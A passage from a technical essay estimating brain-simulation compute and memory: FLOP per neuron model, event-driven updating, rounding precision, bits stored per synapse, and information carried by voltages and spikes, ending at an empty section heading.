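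A much higher figure comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They used a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal neuron from the cortex, with branching dendrites and NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the local voltage. They then trained a deep artificial network to take the spikes arriving at the synapses and predict the neuron's voltage and whether it would fire in each millisecond. A seven-layer network did this well, and running it takes about 1e7 FLOP per simulated millisecond, about 8,000 times as many as a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neuron.

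The network's score for predicting spikes was about 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain one than a randomly chosen millisecond without. A score of 0.99 is impressive but less exact than it sounds, because a neuron that fires once per second has 999 silent milliseconds for every spike, and on average the network ranks about ten of them above the millisecond with the spike.

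The result shows that 1e7 FLOP is enough to imitate this neuron model to that accuracy, but fewer may be enough, since a general-purpose network has to learn from examples what a better-suited model could have built in. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a network with one hidden layer was enough. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2024) designed a model around slowly decaying memory variables and dendritic branches. It matched the full neuron model with fewer than ten thousand trainable parameters, compared with millions in the earlier network. If each parameter enters one multiply-accumulate per millisecond, this model needs roughly 2e4 FLOP, 500 times less. Even that may be more than a brain model needs, because both groups tried to match everything that shapes the neuron's output, whether or not the rest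 of the brain uses it.

### Updating by the clock or by the event

A clock-driven program updates its variables at every time step, while an event-driven program updates them only when a spike arrives. Synapses are idle most of the time, so event-driven updates to them take far fewer operations.

At 1 Hz, a synapse receives a spike in one of every thousand 1 ms steps. A program that visits every synapse at every step therefore makes a thousand updates for each synaptic event. With 1e14 synapses at 1 Hz, the reference tally of 1e14 events per second becomes 1e17 updates per second, almost all of which add zero. In general, the multiplier is

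1 / (firing rate × step length).

If the tally comes from 1e15 synapses at 0.1 Hz instead, the multiplier is 10,000 and the count is 1e18. Using steps of 0.1 ms makes the count ten times larger in both cases. A standard artificial network would do this redundant work, because it would process spikes by multiplying a full table of synaptic weights by a list of ones and zeros. This method can still be faster on a graphics processor, which is built for such multiplications.

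For neurons, the advantage of event-driven updating is much smaller. Dividing the reference tally by 86 billion neurons gives about 1,160 events per second per neuron, or slightly more than one per millisecond. An integrate-and-fire neuron on a 1 ms clock needs 4,000 FLOP per second for its steps and 1,160 for adding the weights, or about 5,200 in total. An event-driven version must compute an exponential at each event to find how much the voltage has decayed since the last one. At Izhikevich's ten operations per exponential, each event takes about 14 FLOP, for a total of about 16,000 per second, roughly three times as many as the clocked version. With 0.1 ms steps, the clocked version needs about 41,000 and the event-driven version needs fewer operations, but event-driven updating works only for models whose equations have an exact solution.

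A program can combine the two methods by updating neurons at fixed time steps and adding synaptic weights only when spikes arrive. This takes about 4.5 FLOP per synaptic event for an integrate-and-fire neuron with 1 ms steps and about 1,000 for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, where nearly all the operations are used to simulate the membrane.

### The time course of a synaptic event

Adding the synaptic weight to the voltage in one jump is a simplification. When transmitter opens channels, the conductance of the membrane (how easily current passes through it) rises and then decays over several milliseconds. Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP per event for this response, which corresponds to one multiplication and one addition for each of 20 samples taken a millisecond apart.

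A program can get the same result for much less by sharing the work among synapses. Suppose that the conductance jumps when a spike arrives and then decays exponentially with the same time constant at every synapse on a neuron. The sum of many such decays is itself a single exponential decay, so the program needs only one conductance variable, g, for the whole neuron:

g_next = g × e^(−h/τ_s) + (weights of the synapses that received a spike)

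Here τ_s is the synaptic time constant, and the weights are now in units of conductance. The decay takes one multiplication per step, and each event takes one addition. To turn the conductance into a current, the program multiplies it by the difference between the synapse's reversal potential (the voltage at which its current stops) and the neuron's present voltage. This takes two more FLOP per step. At slightly more than one event per millisecond, the total is between 3 and 4 FLOP per event, compared with Sarpeshkar's 40.

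Zanichelli and colleagues describe more realistic versions, and most of them allow the same shortcut. A response that rises gradually is the difference of two exponentials and needs two shared variables. Excitatory and inhibitory synapses need separate variables because they have different reversal potentials, and each compartment also needs its own. Sharing fails when a synapse's response depends on its own past spikes, as with short-term depression, in which each spike uses up resources that take time to recover. The program can still skip such a synapse between spikes and calculate the recovery when the next one arrives, which takes an exponential and a few other operations per spike. Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOP is therefore more than the time course alone needs, but reasonable for a synapse that also has short-term dynamics.

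### Why the simulation needs more bits than the signal

Even if noise leaves only a few levels of a voltage distinguishable, a simulator needs more bits than it takes to tell those levels apart, because it computes each voltage from the previous one in very small increments. According to *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust against low synaptic weight resolution* (2021), the simulator NEST uses 64 bits for the weight of each synapse and another 24 for its delay, though much of that is surely unnecessary.

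An integrate-and-fire neuron with a 20 ms time constant, simulated in 0.1 ms steps, loses 0.1/20, or 0.5%, of its voltage in each step. If the program stores the voltage as an 8-bit integer, with 256 levels, and rounds each result to the nearest level, a voltage below level 100 never decays, because the leak is always less than half a level. At level 99, for example, the leak is 0.495 levels, so the new voltage of 98.505 rounds back to 99. If sixteen inputs of 6 levels each arrive over the course of an hour, the simulated neuron ends up at level 96, whereas in a real neuron the voltage from each input would decay within a fraction of a second.

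Shortening the step reduces the error in time but increases the error from rounding. With 1 ms steps, the leak is 5% per step and rounds to zero only below level 10.

One remedy is to store the voltage in a wider accumulator, one with more bits than the inputs and outputs have. With eight extra bits for fractions of a level, the leak rounds to zero only when the voltage is below 0.4 of an original level. Another remedy is to use the exact exponential formula with longer steps. Over 5 ms without input, the voltage should fall by 22%, so level 99 becomes 77. The program rounds once instead of fifty times, and only levels 1 and 2 fail to decay.

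Stochastic rounding keeps the narrow format and the short steps. The program rounds up or down at random, with a probability that depends on the remainder, instead of always choosing the nearest level. In the example, 98.505 becomes 99 with probability 50.5% and 98 with probability 49.5%. The average is 98.505, so the voltage decays at the right rate on average, with some added randomness.

Hopkins, Mikaitis and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations*, using SpiNNaker, a computer for simulating spiking networks. Its processors have only integer arithmetic, so the team used fixed-point numbers, which are integers with some bits reserved for a fraction. They simulated Izhikevich's model in 0.1 ms steps with a constant input current, and compared the time of the 650th spike with its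 time in a 64-bit floating-point simulation. The table shows the smallest and largest errors across two types of neuron and four numerical methods, only two of which they tested at 16 bits.

| Arithmetic | Error at 32 bits | Error at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point | 3 to 30 ms | not tested |
| Fixed-point, always rounding down | 10 to 356 ms | 2,391 to 22,786 ms |
| Fixed-point, rounding to nearest | 2 to 68 ms | 686 to 893 ms, or no spikes at all |
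| Fixed-point, stochastic rounding (average of 100 runs) | 1 to 4 ms | 363 to 889 ms |

At 32 bits, stochastic rounding came closest to the reference in seven of the eight cases. Rounding to nearest used the same number format, so the improvement came from the rounding method and not from extra precision. At 16 bits, one type of neuron never fired with rounding to nearest, because an intermediate result rounded to zero and the voltage stopped changing, which is another form of the vanishing leak. Stochastic rounding made the neuron fire again, but with a large delay. Most of the 16-bit variables had only 7 bits for the fraction, and Hopkins and colleagues expect that rescaling them would help.

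Stochastic rounding needs random numbers, but they don't have to be very good. Six random bits per rounding worked as well as the full number, while four caused some loss of accuracy. In early measurements, stochastic rounding took about 30% longer than rounding to nearest. Hopkins and colleagues also tried adding a little noise to the input current instead, which audio engineers call dither. Dither needs only one random number per step, while stochastic rounding needs one for each multiplication, and one of their methods has 14 multiplications per step. Dither often improved accuracy too, but less reliably.

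These results affect any estimate in bit-operations, because adding an 8-bit weight to a 32-bit voltage takes about 32 one-bit steps instead of 8. An estimate based only on the signal's 8 bits would understate the work by a factor of four. The effect on memory is negligible, because a neuron stores only one or two voltages but more than a thousand synaptic weights.

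## How many bits a synaptic weight stores

Each extra bit of precision per weight adds 12.5 terabytes to the memory of a brain model with 1e14 synapses. Published estimates of the precision of real weights range from about one bit to nearly five. Most are based on anatomical measurements, because a synapse's size is a good indicator of its strength.

Excitatory synapses in the cortex and hippocampus (a structure involved in forming new memories) are usually on spines, tiny protrusions from the dendrite with a rounded head and a thin neck. Larger heads have more receptors, and the axon terminals opposite them have more vesicles ready for release and a higher release probability. Researchers therefore measure head volume as a proxy for synaptic weight.

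### Pairs of synapses with the same history

If past activity determines a synapse's size, two synapses with the same history should be the same size, and any difference between them indicates how imprecise the process is. An axon sometimes makes two synapses on the same dendrite, and Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used such pairs as a natural experiment in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. Both synapses in a pair receive the same spikes, and the receiving cell's activity is nearly the same for both.

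The team used electron microscope images of thin slices to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 × 6 × 5 micrometres. It contained 449 synapses, including 287 on spines that lay entirely within the block. Ten pairs of spines shared both an axon and a dendrite, and tissue from two other rats supplied seven more. (The team excluded an unusual axon terminal that served three spines at once.)

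Spine heads that shared both an axon and a dendrite had very similar volumes. Their coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, had a median of 0.083. In a typical pair, the volumes differed by about 17% of their mean, as with heads of 0.100 and 0.118 cubic micrometres. Small synapses matched as closely as large ones, in proportion to their size. Synapses from one axon on different dendrites had a CV of 0.39 and matched no better than random pairs, and spines on the same dendrite with different axons didn't match either.

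### From 17 pairs to 26 sizes

The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many different sizes fit into this range if each has a CV of 0.083. They spaced the sizes so that a spine falls within its own size's interval 69% of the time and within a neighbour's the other 31%:

N = log(60) / log(1 + 2 × CV × z)

Here z is about 1.015, the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that enclose 69% of a Gaussian distribution. Each size is therefore about 17% larger than the one before, and N is 26.3. Since log2(26.3) is 4.7, a synapse with this many sizes can store 4.7 bits.

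*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites this result as "roughly 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse", which confuses bits with states. Bartol and colleagues found 26 states, which is about 4.7 bits. A synapse with 4.7 states would store only 2.2 bits. The mistake has little effect on Sharma's order-of-magnitude estimate of 1e15 bytes for the brain's memory, because 1e15 synapses would store about 6e14 bytes at 4.7 bits each and 3e14 bytes at 2.2 bits.

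The 69% threshold is a convention from research on perception. With a threshold of 76%, Bartol and colleagues get about 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits. A threshold of 95% would still give 15 sizes, or 3.9 bits. The number of bits changes slowly because it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of sizes.

A more serious problem is that 0.083 probably underestimates the scatter. Two values drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution differ by less than 0.95 standard deviations half of the time. The median difference between partners was about 17% of their mean, so the standard deviation should also be about 17% of the mean, twice the value in the formula. Part of this gap comes from calculating a standard deviation from only two values, and the rest from taking the median. The table applies the same formula under different assumptions.

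| CV | Threshold | Sizes in a 60-fold range | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083, as published | 69% | 26 | 4.7 |
| 0.083 | 76% | 23 | 4.5 |
| 0.083 | 95% | 15 | 3.9 |
| 0.12, corrected for samples of two | 69% | 19 | 4.2 |
| 0.174, also corrected for the median | 69% | 14 | 3.8 |

The last row assumes Gaussian scatter, which 17 pairs are too few to confirm. Bartol and colleagues calculate that 17 random pairs would match this closely only once in 5,000 times, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But size is an imperfect measure of strength. They note that their estimate of variability is about ten times lower than a neocortical estimate based on release probabilities. If synapses of the same size differ in strength, there are fewer distinguishable weights than distinguishable sizes.

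### Why other methods give fewer bits

*Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the ten pairs from the same block of tissue, using the standard correction for small samples. This correction multiplies the standard deviation of a pair by √2, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in the median CV from 0.083 to 0.12.

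They then sorted 288 spine heads by volume and put the smallest in a bin, together with every head whose CV with it was below 0.12. The smallest remaining head started the next bin, and this repeated until every head was in a bin. Within a bin, the largest head can be about 19% larger than the smallest. It would take about 30 such bins to cover the full range of volumes, which was 163-fold in this analysis, but the procedure skips gaps that contain no spines and produced 24 bins, with a standard error of 5.4.

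The 24 sizes are not equally common. The fullest bin contains 36 of the 288 heads, while others contain only a few. Samavat and colleagues therefore calculated the entropy, which takes account of how common each size is, and got 4.1 bits, equivalent to about 17 equally common sizes. If all 24 sizes were equally common, a synapse could store log2(24) = 4.59 bits. A 2022 conference abstract, *Using Shannon Information to Probe the Precision of Synaptic Strengths*, had already reported 24 states and 4.1 bits.

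The new method is less sensitive to outliers. When Samavat and colleagues added one very large spine from an older study, their count rose from 24 to 25, whereas the 2015 method gave 39 sizes because it fills the whole range with evenly spaced sizes, even where there are no spines. Samavat and colleagues also count the lack of an adjustable threshold as an advantage, but setting the bin width to the median CV is still a choice. It is a generous one, because half of the matched pairs differ by more than that, so two synapses with the same history would often end up in different bins.

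Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, didn't use pairs. They collected the means and standard deviations of spine sizes from published studies of several mammals, including humans, and estimated the noise theoretically. Filaments of the protein actin give a spine its shape, and they constantly gain and lose small units at random. Karbowski and Urban calculate that this makes a spine's volume fluctuate by about

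Δx = 0.226 × V^(5/6),

where V is the mean volume in cubic micrometres. They then compute the entropy of the volumes at a resolution of Δx. Across species and brain regions, spine volumes and areas mostly store between 1.9 and 3.4 bits, which corresponds to 4 to 10 states. For spine volumes in the rat hippocampus, the result is 2.7 to 2.8 bits.

The assumed noise explains almost all of the difference between this result and Samavat's. The spine heads in Samavat's sample have a mean volume of 0.031 cubic micrometres, for which the formula gives a Δx of 0.0125, or 40% of the mean. With this resolution, the entropy can be at most

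log2(2.718 × 0.031 / 0.0125) = 2.75 bits,

and the sample should come close to that maximum, because its standard deviation is about equal to its mean. The same spines therefore store about 2.75 bits with Karbowski and Urban's noise and 4.1 bits with Samavat's bins.

The matched pairs suggest that 40% is too high for the rat hippocampus. If volumes fluctuated that much, partners of average size would typically differ by about 38%, not 17%. Karbowski and Urban also use the same Δx for every spine in a population, which makes many small spines indistinguishable, even though small partners matched as closely as large ones in proportion to their size. They acknowledge that changing Δx by half can change the entropy by as much as 40%. The most plausible estimate for these synapses is 3 to 4 bits, based on a standard deviation of 17%, which lies between the two assumptions.

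This estimate may not apply to the rest of the brain. Karbowski and Urban find that spines in the cerebellum are unusually uniform, so their sizes can store much less information. The number of bits can also change with experience. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity*, a study of another part of the rat hippocampus, reports that strengthening synapses through intense stimulation increases it.

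### Two strengths or many

Spine sizes measured at one moment don't show how an individual synapse changes. In *All-or-none potentiation at CA3-CA1 synapses*, Petersen, Malenka and colleagues (1998) studied what were probably single synapses in the same part of the hippocampus. Each synapse strengthened either fully or not at all, and different synapses had different thresholds. A large group of such synapses could seem to strengthen gradually because its members switch at different times.

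Later recordings showed these synapses switching suddenly in both directions, with each switch taking less than a minute. About three-quarters of the synapses started out weak. A synapse with two possible strengths and this starting distribution stores 0.81 bits. However, Enoki and colleagues reported in 2009 that single hippocampal synapses change by graded amounts, mainly through their release probability.

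In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) found evidence of both kinds of variation in the mouse visual cortex. They mapped 1,960 synapses between 334 neurons of one type. On a logarithmic scale, two overlapping bell curves fitted the distribution of spine volumes much better than one. The curve for small synapses accounts for 77% of the total and is centred on 0.038 cubic micrometres, while the curve for large synapses is centred on 0.17. Because the curves overlap, some synapses in the small group are larger than some in the large group.

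The map included 160 connections in which one neuron made exactly two synapses on another. These synapses were often far apart, with a median distance of 46.5 micrometres. If one synapse in a pair was in the large group, the other usually was too. The remaining variation within each group was uncorrelated between the two synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that activity may determine the group, while spontaneous fluctuations may cause much of the variation within it. In that case, activity would control only about 0.78 bits per synapse, and most of the 4.7 bits would be noise.

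This is hard to reconcile with the close match in the hippocampus, unless the distance between synapses matters. Bartol's pairs were only a few micrometres apart on the same dendrite, so they shared local voltage changes and chemical signals that synapses on distant branches do not. The graded part of a weight could then store information about local activity. Neither study tests this explanation. The evidence for two groups is also limited, because the two peaks were only just statistically significant in the paired synapses (p = 0.04) and disappeared in a broader population of cortical synapses.

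A digital model may need to include the graded variation in synaptic weights even if that variation is noise. A simulation meant to reproduce the present behaviour of a particular brain has to use that brain's current weights, whatever caused them. A model that only has to perform the same tasks could ignore variation that stores no information, unless the variation itself is useful.

### How much information a network can retrieve

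The number of distinguishable synapse sizes sets an upper limit on how much information a synapse can store. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that an ideal observer could reach this limit by inspecting the synapse directly, whereas a brain must retrieve memories through neural activity. A single spike reveals little about a weight because transmission often fails. *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* therefore defines a network's capacity as the mutual information between its stored and retrieved patterns, divided by the number of synapses.

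The two measures can give very different results. A Hopfield network is a standard model of associative memory in which every neuron connects to every other. Each memory is a pattern that gives every neuron the value +1 or −1. To store a pattern, the network multiplies the values of each pair of neurons and adds the product to the weight between them. Retrieval breaks down above about 0.14 patterns per neuron, so a network of 1,000 neurons can store about 140 patterns of 1,000 bits each, or 140,000 bits. The network has about a million synapses, so it stores about 0.14 bits per synapse.

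Each weight in this network is the sum of 140 terms, each +1 or −1, so it can take 141 values. Its entropy is about 4.6 bits. Measuring the weights would give almost as many bits per synapse as Bartol and colleagues found, but the network can retrieve only about a thirtieth of that amount.

Having fewer possible weights doesn't necessarily reduce the capacity. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) found that synapses with a limited number of states, in which new memories gradually overwrite old ones, store about as much as continuous, unbounded ones. This holds if the number of synapses per neuron is below a critical value, which is comparable to the numbers found in biology. Even two states can be enough for a network to store memories. *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* (Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel, 2014) calculated the capacity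 of several such networks, including one that is shown each pattern only once.

The wiring also stores some of the information. If an axon can form a synapse with any of 1,000 neurons, it takes about 10 bits to specify which one, more than twice as many as the weight stores.

### How wide the stored number must be

A simulator can store 26 synaptic weights in 5 bits each only if its number format has suitable spacing. Bartol and colleagues' sizes increase in steps of about 17%, while integers are evenly spaced. If the smallest weight is 1 and the largest is 60, the two smallest weights differ by only 0.17. An integer format with steps this small needs about 350 values to reach 60, which takes 9 bits.

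A 5-bit floating-point format, with 3 bits for the exponent and 2 for the digits, is more efficient. It has four values for each doubling. A 60-fold range is slightly less than six doublings, so it contains about 24 values. Rounding a weight to the nearest value causes a typical error of 5 to 6%, which adds little to a biological scatter of 17%. For a simulation with fixed weights, 5 bits are therefore about as good as 32, and the 8 bits Carlsmith suggested leave some room for error.

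A simulator may have to store which neuron each synapse connects to as well as the synapse's weight, in which case using fewer bits per weight reduces total memory only slightly. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so the addresses for 1e14 synapses would take up about 460 terabytes, compared with about 60 terabytes for 5-bit weights. Reducing the weights from 8 bits to 5 would save less than 40 terabytes.

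Learning requires more precision. If each learning event increases a weight by 1% but the available values are 17% apart, rounding to the nearest value cancels every increase, just as it cancelled the leak in the 8-bit voltage. Even a synapse with only two stable strengths can need a variable with more than two values. *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* describes a model by Graupner and Brunel in which a synapse's efficacy can take any value from 0 to 1. Between learning events, it drifts slowly towards 1 if above 0.5 and towards 0 if below. A single bit could record where the synapse ends up, but the simulator needs the intermediate values to compute that outcome.

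As with the voltage, stochastic rounding would let the simulator keep the narrow format. A 1% increase would then raise the weight by a full 17% step about once every 17 events.

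## How many bits voltages and spikes carry

Unlike a synaptic weight, which may stay the same for hours, a neuron's voltage changes from one millisecond to the next. Describing the precision of a changing signal requires both the number of bits in a single reading and the number of independent readings per second. Some of the best measurements of both come from flies, because experimenters can control what a fly sees and record from the same type of cell in one animal after another.

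### Separating signal from noise

The basic method is to repeat a stimulus many times and average the responses. The average is the part of the response that the stimulus reliably produces, and the difference between this average and a single response counts as noise. De Ruyter van Steveninck and Bialek, in *Timing and Counting Precision in the Blowfly Visual System*, repeatedly showed blowflies the same random two-second pattern of flickering light and recorded a photoreceptor's voltage each time. The recordings had the same overall shape but differed in detail.

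Fast fluctuations usually disappear into the noise before slow ones do, so the analysis computes the SNR separately at each frequency. A signal that contains frequencies up to B hertz can take 2B independent values per second. If the SNR is the same at all these frequencies, multiplying 2B by the effective bits per value gives

information rate = B × log2(1 + SNR) bits per second.

For example, a signal with an SNR of 15 up to 100 Hz carries 400 bits per second. If the SNR varies with frequency, the total rate is the sum of the contributions from many narrow bands.

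Some of the measured noise comes from the stimulus itself. Photons arrive at random moments, so even a perfect detector would respond slightly differently each time the same light was shown. De Ruyter van Steveninck and Bialek found that the performance of blowfly photoreceptors is well within a factor of ten of that of an ideal photon counter, at frequencies up to 50–100 Hz and light levels up to about 300,000 photons per second.

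### The precision of a voltage

Christof Koch, in the textbook *Biophysics of Computation* (1999), doubted that the resolution of a neuron's voltage or internal calcium concentration is better than about 1 part in 100, which is 6 to 7 bits (log2(100) is about 6.6). If rest and threshold are 20 mV apart, 1 part in 100 is 0.2 mV. Koch's figure is a rough upper limit, and it is below the 8 bits that Carlsmith suggested. By the Gaussian formula, 6.6 bits require an SNR of about 10,000.

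In the fly's eye, neither the photoreceptors nor the large monopolar cells (LMCs) they drive fire spikes. Both use graded signals, in which the voltage itself controls how much transmitter the cell releases. Six photoreceptors that look in the same direction drive each LMC. In *The rate of information transfer at graded-potential synapses* (1996), de Ruyter van Steveninck and Laughlin measured how much information passes from photoreceptors to LMCs in the blowfly, and found that LMCs can carry information three to five times as fast as spiking axons.

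Mansour, Takalo, Kemppainen and colleagues (2026) recorded from houseflies and report rates of up to about 2,500 bits per second for photoreceptors and 4,100 for LMCs in *Synaptic high-frequency jumping synchronises vision to high-speed behaviour*. According to a 2025 preprint of the paper, these are more than double the rates previously measured in blowflies, which would put the earlier figures below about 1,250 and 2,050.

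Much of the increase comes from the stimulus. Earlier experiments typically used continuous, low-contrast random flicker. Mansour and colleagues also used bright bursts separated by short dark intervals, to imitate what a fly sees as it turns quickly in flight. A housefly photoreceptor catches photons in roughly 41,000 to 74,000 membrane folds, and each fold has to recover after responding to a photon. Under continuous bright light, many folds are still recovering at any moment, but the dark intervals give them time to recover before the next burst. The same type of photoreceptor carried 600 to 1,000 bits per second with random flicker and 1,200 to 2,500 with bursts.

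Dividing each rate by twice the bandwidth gives the average number of bits per independent reading. The table uses the highest rate for each condition, and the bandwidth is the range of frequencies at which the SNR is above 1.

| Cell and stimulus | Bandwidth | Bits per second | Bits per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoreceptor, random flicker | 210 Hz | 1,000 | 2.4 |
| Photoreceptor, bursts | 440 Hz | 2,500 | 2.8 |
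| LMC, bursts | 920 Hz | 4,100 | 2.2 |

So even these unusually precise cells average less than 3 bits per reading. They reach high rates because they signal quickly. Their precision is much better at some frequencies than at others, and the photoreceptors' SNR peaks at about 2,000, which corresponds to 5.5 bits. This is still about one bit below Koch's limit. (An LMC can carry more information than a single photoreceptor only because it combines six of them.)

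The difference between 3 and 7 bits has a moderate effect on an estimate in bit-operations. Suppose a model multiplies a 5-bit synaptic weight by a gain that depends on the receiving neuron's voltage. This takes 15 one-bit steps with a 3-bit gain and 35 with a 7-bit gain. At the reference tally of 1e14 synaptic events per second, the total rises from 1.5e15 to 3.5e15 bit-operations per second, while the count in FLOP stays the same.

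### The timing of a spike

Converting a graded voltage into spikes can lose most of its information. *The efficiency of sensory information coding by mechanoreceptor neurons* (1997) reports that in a mechanoreceptor, a sensory neuron that responds to mechanical force, the graded voltage has a capacity of more than 2,000 bits per second but the spikes have a capacity of only about 200.

A spike carries its information in its timing. Suppose exactly one spike arrives during a 100 ms window and is equally likely to come at any moment. If the receiver can determine the spike's time to within 1 ms, there are 100 possible times, and the spike carries log2(100) ≈ 6.6 bits. With a precision of 10 ms, there are 10 possible times, so it carries 3.3 bits.

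Real spikes don't fall neatly into bins. If their timing has Gaussian jitter with a standard deviation of σ, which is small compared to the window, one spike carries about

log2(window / (4.13 × σ)) bits.

A standard deviation of 1 ms therefore has the same effect as bins about 4 ms wide, and the spike carries 4.6 bits instead of 6.6. With a standard deviation of 2 ms, it carries 3.6 bits.

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, measured this jitter in slices of rat cortex. They blocked synaptic input, injected the same current into a neuron repeatedly and compared the times of its spikes. With a constant current lasting 0.9 seconds, the standard deviation of spike timing was 0.62 ms for the first spike but 31 ms for the last, because slight variations in the intervals between spikes added up. The number of spikes was much more reproducible,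 with a coefficient of variation of 0.10.

They then added random fluctuations to the current, to imitate the combined effect of many synapses. When they repeated the same fluctuating current, most responses had a precision of 1 to 2 ms throughout the recording, and every neuron they analysed could fire with a precision below 1 ms. A sudden rise in current makes the neuron fire at a particular moment, so earlier timing errors don't accumulate. Slower fluctuations gave less precise spikes. Sometimes a spike also appeared, disappeared or shifted by tens of milliseconds.

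These results show that the mechanism that generates spikes is precise, but the neurons received a clean current through an electrode, so spikes may be less precise in a working brain. Mainen and Sejnowski note that unreliable synaptic transmission would probably make the timing less precise.

### Bits per spike

*Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains* (Strong, Koberle and colleagues, 1998) measured how much information spikes carry in an intact fly, without assuming which features of the spike train matter. The team recorded from H1, a neuron that responds to horizontal motion across the whole visual field, while the fly watched stripes move randomly from side to side.

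Their method divides the recording into short bins and writes 1 for a bin with a spike and 0 for a bin without one. With 3 ms bins, a 30 ms stretch becomes a ten-digit binary word. The frequencies of the different words over a long recording give the total entropy of the spike train, which measures how varied its patterns are. The experimenters then repeat one stimulus many times and measure how much the words vary at the same moment in each repeat. This is the noise entropy. Subtracting it from the total leaves the information about the stimulus:

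157 bits per second − 79 bits per second = 78 bits per second.

The H1 neuron carries 1.8 bits of information about the stimulus per spike, which is about half of its spike train's capacity. Strong and colleagues also analysed a small set of recordings from motion-sensitive neurons in monkey visual cortex and found about 2 bits per spike with 5 ms bins.

The result depends heavily on bin size. As the bins shrank from 800 ms to 2 ms, the total entropy per second increased roughly 40-fold, and the information increased about in proportion, to as much as 90 bits per second. An 800 ms bin typically contains thirty spikes. Scaling down from 90 bits per second suggests that their count carries only about 2 bits, roughly as much as a single spike carries at fine resolution.

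The stripes moved in random steps every 2 ms, which favours fine timing because a spike count over 800 ms can't track such fast changes. But de Ruyter van Steveninck and Bialek also recorded H1 outdoors on a sunny day, with more natural motion, and again found an efficiency of about 50% down to millisecond precision. The fly also has little time to count spikes. Strong and colleagues put its behavioural response time at 30 ms, during which H1 fires only one or two spikes on average.

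Neurons that fire less often could carry more bits per spike, because a rare spike has more possible times. If spikes occur at random and bins are short, the maximum is about

log2(2.718 / (firing rate × bin width)) bits per spike.

With 3 ms bins, the capacity is 4.5 bits per spike for H1 firing at 40 Hz and 9.8 bits per spike for a neuron that fires once per second. These are upper limits, and H1's efficiency of 50% may not apply to quiet neurons in the human cortex.

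### Rate codes, timing codes and operations

If neurons use a rate code, only the number of spikes in a given time window matters. A neuron that fires between 0 and 10 times in a 100 ms window can produce 11 different counts, so each count carries at most 3.5 bits, and less if the counts are noisy. A digital model can store each count in 4 bits and multiply it by the synaptic weight once per window, so each spike in a busy window accounts for only a fraction of those bits.

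With a timing code, one spike can carry several bits but still needs only one addition. The extra information is in the timing of that addition. Bostrom's 5 bits per signal is plausible for a well-timed spike, but these bits don't increase the addition's bit width.

Precise timing instead makes the simulation more expensive by requiring shorter time steps. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 FLOP per step. For 86 billion neurons, that is 3.4e13 FLOP/s with 10 ms steps and 3.4e14 FLOP/s with 1 ms steps. Adding one FLOP for each event in the reference tally brings the totals to 1.3e14 and 4.4e14. Ten times finer timing therefore raises the estimate by a factor of about 3.3, although it adds the same 3.3 bits to a spike as in the 100 ms example. (That the two numbers match is a coincidence.)

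### How much of the variation is noise

All these measurements treat any difference between repeats as noise. Brette (2015) objects in *Philosophy of the Spike* that repeating a stimulus doesn't restore the brain to the same state. A cortical neuron's response may vary because the animal's attention, expectations or recent experience have changed. Part of the "noise" could then be a precise response to inputs that the experimenter didn't control.

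Brette cites recordings from the visual cortex in which the activity of neighbouring neurons accounted for much of the variation between repeats. He also points out that neurons can seem unreliable individually while being precise as a group. Suppose two neurons have the same effect on their targets, and exactly one must fire at a given moment. A tiny difference in their states may determine which one fires. Each neuron then looks random to an experimenter who records it alone, even though the pair always produces one spike at the right time.

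This could substantially change estimates of precision. If a stimulus accounts for three-quarters of the variance of a neuron's voltage, the measured SNR is 3, which gives 1 effective bit. But if other inputs explain three-quarters of the remaining variance, the true noise is only a sixteenth of the total, so the SNR is 15 and the voltage carries 2 bits. The possible error is easier to limit for spikes. Even if all of H1's variation were signal, it would carry 157 bits per second (3.6 bits per spike) instead of 78, at the same 3 ms resolution.

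One reply is that the neurons receiving these spikes face much of the same variation. They have no direct access to the animal's attention or the state of the network, only to what arrives through their own synapses. If a spike comes 5 ms late for a reason that none of their other inputs reflect, the delay is noise for them, whatever caused it. A digital model performing the same task wouldn't need to reproduce that delay.

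This reply is convincing for variation that affects each neuron independently, but much less so for variation that neurons share. If a change in attention delays a hundred neurons by the same 5 ms, their spikes still arrive together, and a receiving neuron can respond to the coincidence. An experimenter who measures each spike from the start of the stimulus would record 5 ms of noise, even though the spikes' timing relative to each other could still be accurate to 1 ms. Brette notes that theories of spike timing generally depend on this relative timing. A simulation with 5 ms steps might lose the relative timing.

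In the housefly work, some of the variation that counts as noise is useful to the fly. Its photoreceptors make tiny movements when the light changes, which help the eye resolve fine detail. The movements are partly random and not quite synchronous, so they also make the voltage less reproducible. In a computer model of the circuit, Mansour and colleagues measured an average of 3,063 bits per second in an LMC with stationary photoreceptors and 2,732 with moving ones, a drop of 11%. The error from counting useful variation as noise could be much larger in the cortex, where experimenters control far less of a neuron's input.

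## Counting synaptic transmissions that fail

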